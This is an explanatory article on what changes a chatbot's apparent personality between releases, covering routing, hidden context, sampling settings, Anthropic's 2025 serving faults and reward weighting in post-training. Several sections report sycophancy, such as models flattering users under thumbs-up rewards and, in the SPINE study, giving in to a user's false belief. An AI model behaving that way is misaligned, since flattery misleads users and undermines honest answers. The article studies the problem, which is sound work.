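# What changes a chatbot's apparent personality between releases

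## How a chatbot's reply is produced and what its personality consists of

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are neural networks that companies train on enormous amounts of text until the networks can plausibly continue almost any passage. People who use a chatbot daily get to know its manner and notice when it changes. They say, for example, that the chatbot used to be kinder or that it has started lecturing.

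A chatbot user is talking to a system that contains one or more models, and vendors have traced real changes in manner to most of the system's parts. The usual explanation, that the company "changed the model", is therefore only sometimes right. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found no consistent distinction between "model" and "system". It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes much the same distinction and gives content filters as an example of an added component. Product names blur the distinction. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and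 a router that chooses between them, and *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) calls the resulting vagueness about the word "model" deliberate.

Call any part of such a system a layer if its developer can change it separately from the others and the change affects the reply. (Engineers also use "layer" for a row of artificial neurons inside a network, which is a different thing.)

### The path of one message

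Suppose someone types, "My dog died this morning and I can't get anything done." Before the model receives this message, the app surrounds it with text the user didn't type in this conversation. This hidden context usually begins with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions for the chatbot. It may also include notes the app saved from earlier conversations (memory), reminders it inserts along the way, and documents or search results it fetched.

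A safety classifier then scores the message for risk. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that detect certain requests or harmful outputs. A classifier acts when the score reaches its threshold, and may trigger a refusal or a fallback, which hands the request to another model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on two recent Claude models cover everything the model reads, so a line in a stored memory or an attached file can trigger a classifier.

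Next, a router decides which model answers. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT may temporarily switch to a different model, one message at a time, when a conversation turns sensitive or emotional (quoted in Willison, 2025). The choice of model also depends on factors such as the user's subscription and remaining allowance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the menu label "GPT-6" leads to GPT-6 Sol at most thinking levels and to GPT-6 Astra at the top one. When a user's thinking allowance runs out, the conversation may continue on another model.

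The chosen model only assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model's weights determine how it assigns these probabilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between a network's nodes, which training adjusts whenever the network makes mistakes.

Developers train much of a model's manner into its weights during post-training, the stage after they build the base model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. Developers first train the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.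 The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weighting shapes the model's final behaviour.

A sampler then uses these probabilities to pick a token. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a random draw from the model's probabilities, with a rule called top-p that limits the draw to the most likely words whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Another common setting, temperature, controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. The chosen token is added to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the reply ends. Early tokens have a large influence because every later token depends on them. A reply that opens with "I'm so sorry" is likely to continue with a paragraph of sympathy, and one that opens with "Here are" is likely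 to continue with a list.

Users of the consumer app normally can't change these settings. Developers and researchers sometimes can if they call a model through the API, the programmatic interface that leaves out most of the consumer app. However, GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature or top-p even there, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

Finally, an output classifier can decline a request before any text appears or partway through a reply, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. If the developer has switched on fallback and the reply is being streamed, a second model continues from the first one's unfinished text, so one answer contains text from two models.

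Products differ in the order of these steps and in how many checks they run. The rough path holds well enough to reason with.

### A distribution over replies

Because the sampler draws at random, the same message sent twice will usually get two different replies. There is no such thing as *the* reply to the message about the dog. There is a whole range of possible replies, some likelier than others, and the path above determines how likely each one is:

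P(y | x) = Σₘ r(m | x, c) · p(y | x, c, m, d)

Here x is the message, y a possible reply, c the hidden context, m a model, r the router's choice and d the sampling settings. The chance that message x gets reply y is a sum over all the models that might answer. Each model contributes the chance that the router picks it, multiplied by the chance that it produces exactly that reply given the message, the hidden context and the settings. The left side includes only x because that is the only input the user typed, but the result also depends on c and d, which are fixed and not shown.

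The last factor is itself a long product, since a model and its sampler build a reply one token at a time:

p(y | x, c, m, d) = p(y₁ | x, c, m, d) · p(y₂ | y₁, x, c, m, d) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x, c, m, d) · …

The formula does not include an output classifier, which can replace y after the model writes it but before it appears on the screen.

A chatbot's apparent personality can be defined as the traits of tone and stance (warmth, directness, caution, flattery) that it shows on average over many replies. One could measure warmth, for example, by having people rate a large sample of replies to a fixed set of messages and averaging the ratings. The personality is called "apparent" because this definition covers only the replies and leaves open whether anything inside the system should be called character.

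One cold reply is poor evidence that a chatbot has become colder. If a stable chatbot gives a curt answer one time in ten, someone who sends it twenty messages has about an 88 percent chance of getting at least one curt answer (1 − 0.9²⁰), and if it arrives on a bad day, it will feel like a change. A large change can also go unnoticed. If the rate of curt answers doubles to one in five, someone who sends five messages still has about a one in three chance of seeing none.

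Because the sum runs over models, the company can change the chatbot's apparent personality by adjusting only the router. If model A gives a warm reply 80 percent of the time and model B 30 percent, and the router sends nine messages in ten to A, then warm replies make up 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75 percent of the total. If the company adjusts the router so that A gets six in ten, the share falls to 60 percent, though both models are unchanged. Two users can also disagree about whether the chatbot is friendly and both be right, because they have different memories stored, and so a different c.

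### Where a change can enter

The symbols give a convenient way to sort the layers, by what a change to each of them does.

| What the change alters | Layers involved | Place in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Post-training | the model m itself |
| What the model reads | System prompt, memory, inserted reminders, retrieved documents | c |
| How the sampler picks tokens | Temperature, top-p, the sampling code | d |
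| Which model answers | Router, fallback, usage limits | r |

Some parts of a chatbot don't fit the formula neatly. A safety classifier that triggers a fallback belongs in the bottom row, but one that blocks a reply acts outside the formula. Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, changes the working text the model produces before its reply. It fits most easily under d, as another setting of the run. The term c appears twice because a new line in memory can change both the model's wording and which model gets the message.

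A named release may change several rows at once. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT's chat tab on 7 October 2026, its *ChatGPT release notes* listed one new model for paying users and another for free users, answers that mix text with visuals and interactive elements, and replies that can begin before the model has finished thinking. Any of these could explain why a user found the chatbot "different" that week. OpenAI says that even an update to a single model often combines many minor adjustments to training that it first tested separately.

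Behaviour can also change without a change of name. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, while an alias is a name that the provider can point at a new version. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* says that snapshots let developers lock in a version so that its behaviour stays consistent. The page describes an alias, chat-latest, which points to a model currently in use in ChatGPT, and it lists no dated snapshot beneath that alias. OpenAI moved chat-latest to a new snapshot on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so a program that called "chat-latest" throughout that period received replies from several versions under the same name.

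A model in the consumer app can also change while keeping the same name. On 10 February 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to make its tone "more measured and grounded", but did not rename it. Its predecessor, GPT-4o, went through five major updates to personality and helpfulness in about a year.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot either. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* warns that developers commonly mistake claude-sonnet-4-6 for an alias because it has no date in it, but it is a snapshot. The similarly named claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated version. Even a snapshot's name doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour, because a snapshot pins the weights while the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can still change. Anthropic says these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and that an infrastructure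 update is the most likely cause when developers notice something odd on a previously stable model. This is the vendor's account of its own system, and outsiders have little means of checking it.

### What users mean by "it changed"

People who complain that a chatbot has changed conflate three things that can change independently. Tone is how a reply sounds, such as warm or flat, plain or flattering. Willingness is whether the chatbot answers, and whether it answers in full. Competence is whether the answer is good.

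Users can easily confuse changes in a chatbot's tone, willingness and competence. A refusal feels cold even when its wording is kind, so users report a drop in willingness as a drop in warmth. If a chatbot adds two sentences of warning and then answers completely, its tone has changed, but users may well call it "censored". Users may also take some time to notice that a chatbot has become less competent if it flatters them. Standard tests mostly measure competence, so they won't settle which of the three has changed. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3 Instant, it conceded that some problems that make ChatGPT frustrating "don't always show up in benchmarks".

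Willingness, competence and tone need to be measured separately. The number of refusals on a fixed set of harmless requests measures willingness, and questions with known answers measure competence. Tone is best rated only on replies that answer the request, since otherwise each new refusal will lower the warmth score and look like a change of temperament. Even then, if a stricter classifier removes the tensest conversations from the sample, the average tone of the rest may improve although the model has not changed.

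Each of the three depends on more than one layer. Willingness is the clearest example. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 combines protections trained into the model with real-time checks around it, and a user who is refused can't easily tell which one was responsible. A fallback to a less capable model can change all three at once.

### One sad message, three replies

The first of three invented replies to the earlier message about the dog is warm: "I'm so sorry. The house must feel wrong without your dog, and of course you can't concentrate. What was your dog like?" Post-training could have produced this reply if raters or users rewarded sympathy. So could a system prompt with instructions to be friendly, or a memory note recording how attached the user was to the dog. The router may have sent the message to a model prepared for emotional conversations. Or the sampler may have happened to draw "I'm so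 sorry" as the opening, and the model continued in the same tone.

The second reply is curt: "Sorry to hear that. Postpone whatever isn't urgent and start with one small task." Post-training might have favoured short answers. The system prompt might include an instruction to be brief, or the chatbot's memory might contain a request for brevity that the user made months ago and forgot. The user might have reached a usage limit that switched the conversation to another model. A low reasoning effort could have led the model to address the productivity problem without considering the grief. The curtness could also be due to chance, since the model samples its words at random from the likely options.

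The third reply is paternalistic: "I'm sorry for your loss. Grief can affect your mental health, and I can't replace a professional. Please contact a counsellor before you return to work." The caution may come from post-training or from a reminder about users in distress that the app added to the hidden context. A classifier may also have classified "can't get anything done" as a sign of crisis and either passed the message to a more careful model or replaced the original reply with a stock text. Sampling is the least likely cause if the advice keeps coming back. The sampler can pick only from what the model already makes probable, so an unlucky draw is a much better explanation for one such reply than for ten in a row.

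## Sampling settings and faults in token selection

Chance in token sampling can explain one cold reply. If a chatbot's replies stay cold for a week, the cause could be a change in the sampling rules, which apply to every token of every answer. The company can change these rules without changing the model's weights.

### Temperature, top-p, top-k and penalties

Before a model assigns probabilities to tokens, it computes a raw score for each one. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, and temperature enters it as a divisor:

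pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token in the model's vocabulary. At T = 1 the sampler uses the model's own probabilities. Below 1 the gaps between scores widen, so probability shifts toward the most likely tokens, and above 1 the gaps shrink. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software instead picks the top token every time. An equivalent method that is easier to do by hand is to raise each of the model's own probabilities to the power 1/T, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

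Top-k and top-p limit which tokens the sampler can choose. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, so a top-k of 1 has the same effect as temperature 0. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a cutoff. A lower cutoff keeps fewer tokens, as *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025) explains. The number kept also varies between draws, and may be one when the model is nearly certain and hundreds when it isn't.

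Repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A frequency penalty subtracts more with each repeat, while a presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount once a token has appeared. A strong penalty could make a chatbot stop saying "sorry" by its third condolence, but it could also suppress necessary words such as "the".

The case of GPT-6 Astra suggests that developers are losing control over these settings, which users of the ordinary apps already cannot change. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or Opus 5 fails with an error if it sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation warns that the model ignores custom values for the same three settings and that custom penalties cause an error. When the temperature and top-p controls disappeared for an earlier Google model, users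 asked for them back in a thread on the company's developer forum, *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*. One reply noted that the API still accepted both settings.

Gemini 3.6 Flash silently ignores its temperature setting. Researchers who vary the setting will see no effect on personality and could wrongly conclude that temperature doesn't influence it.

### A warm chatbot turned curt with the same weights

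Suppose the model has four possible openings for its reply to the message about the dog, each a single token to keep the arithmetic simple. Three are warm, with a probability of 0.2 each, and one is curt, with a probability of 0.4.

Suppose a chatbot has three warm ways to open a reply, each with probability 0.2, and one curt way with probability 0.4. At temperature 1, it opens warmly 60 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T, which is 2. Each warm opening then has a weight of 0.04 and the curt one 0.16, so the warm share falls to 0.12 / 0.28, or about 43 percent. At temperature 0, the sampler always picks the curt opening because it is the most likely of the four.

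At temperature 1 with top-p set to 0.5, the sampler first takes the curt opening, which has a probability of 0.4. That is short of 0.5, so it adds one warm opening, bringing the total to 0.6. The other two warm openings are excluded, so the warm share is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third.

| Setting | Share of warm openings |
|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 68% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 43% |
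| Temperature 0 | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.99 | 60% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.5 | 33% |

If a chatbot's single most likely opening is curt but three warm alternatives are together more likely, it more often opens warmly than curtly at temperature 1 and always opens curtly at temperature 0. A regular user who saw this change would probably be convinced that the company had replaced the model, even though the sampler added no disposition that the model lacked.

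A low temperature favours whatever output is already most probable, so it does not necessarily make a chatbot colder. If one warm opening has a probability of 0.4 and three curt ones have 0.2 each, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the warm share from 40 to 57 percent. At 0, the chatbot always uses the warm opening.

The effect also depends on how evenly the model divides its probability. If it gives a warm opening 0.97 and a curt one 0.03, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the warm share from 97 to 99.9 percent, which no user will notice. The earlier example shows that sampling can change apparent tone, but whether it does in practice depends on which of the two cases real chatbots resemble.

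### Temperature experiments on real models

Post-training tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few options, so sampling settings have less effect on what it writes. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tested this on OLMo 3 7B, a small open model with released versions from successive stages of training. Each version wrote stories at 20 combinations of temperature (0.2 to 1.0) and top-p (0.85 to 1.0), and an automated judge decided which of two stories more closely resembled a third. For the version trained only on example replies, the share of stories the judge matched with another by the same version fell from 99.2 to 76.9 percent as the temperature rose. Temperature had little effect on the versions trained further on preferences. Top-p had no consistent effect.

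*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) allows a direct comparison between sampling settings and training. Changing base models' sampling settings from one common pair (temperature 1.0, top-p 0.7) to another (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95) reduced the diversity of meaning in their outputs by 11 percent on average. Training the base model on examples of reasoning reduced it by 62 percent.

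Personality questionnaires give more direct evidence about personality than measures of variety do. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) has the largest effects reported from such questionnaires. It tested six small open models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on a standard 60-item test of the "Big Five" traits at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. As the temperature rose, neuroticism scores fell (r = −0.59) and extraversion scores rose (r = 0.50). Agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness showed no significant trend.

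Those are sizeable correlations, but I wouldn't — rather, a careful reader shouldn't — build much on them.

The models answered each item once per temperature, and the correlations pool all six models. Temperature accounts for only 35 and 25 percent of the variance in the two scores. Scores were fairly stable up to a temperature of about 0.5 and erratic above that. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou call the analysis exploratory. Each answer was also a single digit from 1 to 5, so a questionnaire item works much like the four openings. A model that is most likely to answer 2 but has a fair chance of answering 4 will average higher at temperature 1 than at 0, with the same weights. That higher average doesn't imply that its conversation would sound different.

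Other tests of this kind found smaller effects. *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024) found that Llama 2's Big Five scores moved by about 0.2 points or less on a five-point scale between temperatures 0.3 and 1. *Beyond BFI* (2025) tried an alternative index on GPT-4o, Qwen2-72B and Llama 3.1-70B at temperatures from 0 to 1 and reported minimal variation, although one of GPT-4o's scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.57. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found mostly trivial differences in the emotions that models express in social situations, even between temperatures 0.2 and 2.0 on the open model Mistral.

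However, the survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which temperature significantly changed most of GPT-3's scores on a six-trait test, and it concludes that the size of the effect varies by model. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave many models clinical questionnaires at up to four temperature settings and found very large relative variation on some scales. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was above 200 percent for depression, anxiety and guilt, though the paper cautions that a mean near zero can inflate it. Clinicians designed these questionnaires for patients, so they are an unreliable way to find out whether a chatbot has become less friendly.

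Writing style is closer to what users notice. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had 16 models continue English and Czech texts in the same style from the first 500 words, then scored the results on dimensions such as narrative versus non-narrative and involved versus informational. They found no systematic difference between temperatures 0 and 1. The same model at the two settings usually landed in the same cluster. One exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, run as a plain text completer, which imitated English style well at 1 and very badly at 0. ChatGPT's long system prompt made a much bigger difference than temperature. With it, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote more like GPT-4 than like itself with a short prompt.

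Temperature has only slight measured effects on creativity, even though that is the quality it is best known for changing. *Recipes for Creativity* (2026) compared temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on four components of creativity and found a significant difference only in originality, which was 0.144 points lower at 0.5 than at 1.5. The standard error was 0.072, so the difference barely meets the usual threshold for significance. *CreativityPrism* (2025) reports that temperature had little influence on the quality of short stories by two open models, and that scores on a creativity index were slightly better at higher temperatures. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no visible correlation between temperature and what it calls convergent creativity.

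The test most relevant to apparent personality concerns sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. In *SPINE* (2026), a simulated user holds a false belief and argues for it over 25 turns, while a judge model records whether the chatbot gives in and asserts the falsehood. The paper ran 100 such conversations with DeepSeek V4 Pro at each of four temperatures:

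| Temperature | Gave in by turn 5 | Gave in by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 93% |
| 0.6 (default) | 50% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 47% | 91% |

The model's phrasing varied with temperature, but its tendency to give in didn't. Similarly, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that raising the temperature from 1 to 2 made an open Qwen model drop many of its stock refusal phrases but only slightly more likely to comply.

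Temperature does reliably change how consistent a model's answers are. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) had models classify the same material repeatedly, and the consistency of Mistral Large's answers fell from 0.973 at temperature 0 to 0.828 at 1.5 on one task and from 0.911 to 0.611 on another. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reports that when models simulate people answering surveys, a higher temperature spreads the answers out without otherwise shifting the distribution. Apparent personality is an average over many replies, so a setting that mainly affects their spread will mostly leave it unchanged.

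*Beacon* (2025) tested GPT-4o and two open models at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. Moderate temperatures caused some drift in style and tone, while high ones made responses incoherent, which users would hardly describe as a change of temperament.

Most of these experiments used small or older models, partly because the newest ones no longer accept the settings, so evidence on the newest models is limited. Still, studies of quite different traits reached similar conclusions, and post-training concentrates the probabilities on fewer tokens, which is a plausible mechanism for the results.

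### Claude's faults of August and September 2025

The best-documented problem at this layer involved faults rather than a deliberate change of settings. In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation at the end of the month and on 17 September published a postmortem describing three separate faults that overlapped in time.

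The earliest was a routing fault. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, initially about 0.8 percent, went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can read at once) of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced load between servers sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, those servers received 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

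About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A fault in so few requests reached so many people because heavy users send a lot of requests. At a rate of 0.8 percent, someone who sends 50 independent requests has a one in three chance of hitting the fault at least once (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). The requests weren't independent, though, because the routing was "sticky": once a wrong server had answered, it was likely to answer the follow-up messages too. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The fault affected few requests sent through other companies' clouds. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI.

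A second fault began corrupting output on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that run on TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. An optimisation meant to speed up the system occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and programmers might get code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

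The third fault, in the sampler's top-k step, had a longer history. In December 2024, engineers noticed that Claude's TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, when the sampler should always choose it. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to a more precise 32-bit format. The rounding differences led parts of the system to rank different tokens highest, so the most probable token could be excluded from selection. Anthropic added a workaround.

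In late August 2025, it deployed a rewrite of the sampling code meant to fix the rounding problem properly, and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the approximate method the system used to find the top tokens quickly. This method was supposed to be imprecise only about unlikely tokens, but it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

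Anthropic confirmed that this third fault affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company was less cautious on 9 September, when its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed Sonnet 4 among the models hit by a bug that ran from 26 August to 5 September. In its later postmortem, the company reported that engineers couldn't reproduce the top-k fault on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution.

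### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic's pre-release tests included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial deployments to small groups, but none of them caught the faults. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a stray token appears halfway through a calculation and the model then corrects itself, a benchmark that checks the final answer does not detect the error, but a person reading the reply sees it.

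The evaluations were also noisy, so a small real decline was hard to tell from chance. Each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, so the reports looked like random deterioration. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed ordinary.

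Outside engineers were sympathetic but had some criticisms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, small automatic checks that a piece of code gives the right result. Anthropic's planned remedies relied instead on more and better evaluations of the model. Hearn's complaint seems fair. A unit test could give the top-k step a list of known probabilities and check that it keeps the largest one, without measuring Claude's quality. It is less certain that such a test would have caught this bug, which was erratic and appeared only under particular conditions.

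### What such a fault looks like to a user

In the example with the dog, dropping the most probable token would remove the curt opening and make the chatbot warm every time. But openings are unusual because there are several reasonable ways to begin. Much of a reply consists of tokens that the model can predict with near certainty, such as the end of a word, the second half of a stock phrase or a closing bracket. Dropping the most probable token in those places leaves the sampler to choose among tokens that are mostly wrong.

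Faults of this kind should therefore produce misspellings, foreign characters, broken code and sudden nonsense on some requests but not others. They damage competence far more than tone. A fault that comes and goes with the batch size is unlikely to cause a steady change in manner, such as shorter condolences in every conversation for a month.

The routing fault is a partial exception because it was sticky, so a user's whole conversation could go to the wrong servers. That user could reasonably feel that Claude was having a bad day. However, Anthropic reports only degraded responses and doesn't mention any shift in warmth or caution.

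### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort sets how much working text a model writes before its reply, often hidden from the user. OpenAI's API reference lists levels starting with "none", "minimal", "low" and "medium". At the minimal level, GPT-5 uses few or no reasoning tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*. Opus 5 has five levels, from "low" to "max", and defaults to "high".

People sometimes lump effort together with temperature because both are settings rather than weights, but they work differently. Temperature changes how the sampler chooses among probabilities that the model has already computed. Effort changes the text that the model has in front of it when it computes the probabilities for the reply. If t stands for the thinking text and e for the effort level, then

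P(y | x, e) = Σₜ P(t | x, e) · P(y | x, t, e)

With enough thinking, the model may first write down that the dog's owner is grieving and then answer accordingly. More effort can therefore add considerations that a brief attempt would have left out, which changing the temperature can't do reliably.

Anthropic warns developers that lowering effort on Opus 5 reduces the amount of thinking but doesn't reliably shorten the visible answer, so those who want brevity should ask for it in the prompt. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, Anthropic also changed how much thinking each effort level produces. It turned thinking on by default in Opus 5, while on Opus 4.8 requests that didn't mention thinking ran without it. A developer who changes only the model's name therefore gets new weights and a new amount of thinking, and can't attribute any difference in manner to the weights alone.

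The two kinds of setting also interfere with each other. OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none", according to a table that developers compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* on OpenAI's forum.

Effort is the more promising of the two explanations for a colder chatbot. Users can often choose a thinking level, and companies have an obvious reason to economise on thinking. They also change the defaults, as Anthropic did for Claude Code in 2026.

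### How likely is a deliberate sampling change?

Temperature is a poor tool for making a chatbot's tone cooler or more businesslike, because its effect on tone is usually small and the direction of that effect depends on which tokens the model ranks first. Rewriting the system prompt is easier and, according to evidence from Milička and colleagues, much more powerful.

Google's *gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3's temperature at its default of 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse performance. Google optimised the model's reasoning for that setting. Other companies' refusal to accept custom values suggests that they do the same. If so, quietly lowering a flagship chatbot's temperature would risk making it less capable, and might not change its tone as intended.

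The one deliberate change on record is modest. After the top-k fault, Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one. It noted that this might slightly alter which tokens near the top-p cutoff remain eligible for selection, and that a few users might want to adjust their top-p. Each token near the cutoff has only a tiny chance of being selected, so a visible change of personality seems very unlikely.

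The lack of other documented cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies rarely publish the temperature of their consumer apps and outsiders would see no announcement if one changed it. But outsiders could detect a large cut in temperature, because repeated answers to the same message would become more alike. If a chatbot has become colder in tone but its replies vary as much as before, a lower temperature is a poor explanation.

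## Reward signals and the manner they train into a model

Post-training largely determines which replies the sampler can choose from, so changing it can make a chatbot more flattering or more brusque in every conversation, at almost any temperature. OpenAI has traced two odd changes in its models' manner to the rewards it used in post-training: a bout of flattery in April 2025, and a growing habit of mentioning goblins, which the company explained a year later.

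### From example replies to a reward model

OpenAI described the usual procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion but hadn't gone through this post-training.

In post-training, the model first learns to imitate example replies. If the examples console a grieving dog owner before offering advice, the model learns to console first. But good examples take work to write, and it is often easier to have people pick the better of two replies.

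Developers use those comparisons to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard recipe. The model from the imitation stage writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks one. Developers then fit the reward model's scores so that they predict these choices as well as possible, usually with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

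P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two replies, and r is the reward (an earlier formula used r for the router). The chance that a reply is preferred depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each reply has a 50 percent chance. A gap of 1 gives the reply with the higher reward a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. So if 73 percent of raters prefer the warm reply about the dog to the curt one, the warm reply's reward should end up about one point higher.

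Raters don't have to explain their choices. They may have liked a reply's sympathy, length or exclamation marks, and the reward model's score will reflect whatever best predicts their choices. Developers then use the reward model to score replies that no person has read.

### How much weight each signal gets

In the reinforcement learning that follows, a developer with several reward signals can combine them in a weighted sum:

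R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y)

Here rᵢ is the score from signal i, such as correctness or user approval, and wᵢ is how much that signal counts. Developers choose these few signal weights, which are separate from the billions of weights inside the model.

If training pursued R alone, the model could end up giving one high-scoring answer over and over, or drift toward strange replies that the reward model scores badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is normally the one from the imitation stage. Training then aims to maximise

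E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The first term is the average reward over the model's replies. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p / p_ref) over the new model's replies, where p and p_ref are the probabilities that the new model and the starting model give a reply. The divergence is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. β sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the starting model, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains.

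The best possible solution has a simple form:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) just rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Ideal training multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a mediocre business plan, and the starting model is equally likely to reply candidly or flatter the user. The main reward signal gives 1 to candour and 0 to flattery. A second signal, based on users' thumbs-up ratings, does the reverse. If β is 0.5 and only the main signal counts, the candid reply is weighted by exp(1 / 0.5) = 7.39 and the flattering one by 1, so 1 / 8.39, or 12 percent, of replies are flattering.

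Now the developer changes the signal weights to 0.6 for the main signal and 0.4 for thumbs-up. The factors become exp(1.2) = 3.32 and exp(0.8) = 2.23. The flattering share more than triples, to 2.23 / 5.55, or 40 percent, even though the main signal still has the larger weight.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs-up signal | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 23% |
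| 1 | 0.4 | 23% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

The middle rows show the effect of each part of the change separately. Weakening the main signal without replacing it raises flattery to 23 percent, and so does adding the thumbs-up signal without weakening the main one. Someone who tested either change by itself might well accept it.

The signal weights alone aren't enough to predict the result, though. Doubling all of them has the same effect as halving β, so the effect of a 0.4 weight depends on the penalty. The starting model matters too. If it flatters in only one of every hundred replies, the same change in weights from 1 and 0 to 0.6 and 0.4 raises flattery from about 0.1 to 0.7 percent, which few users would notice.

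### Why approval ratings favour agreement

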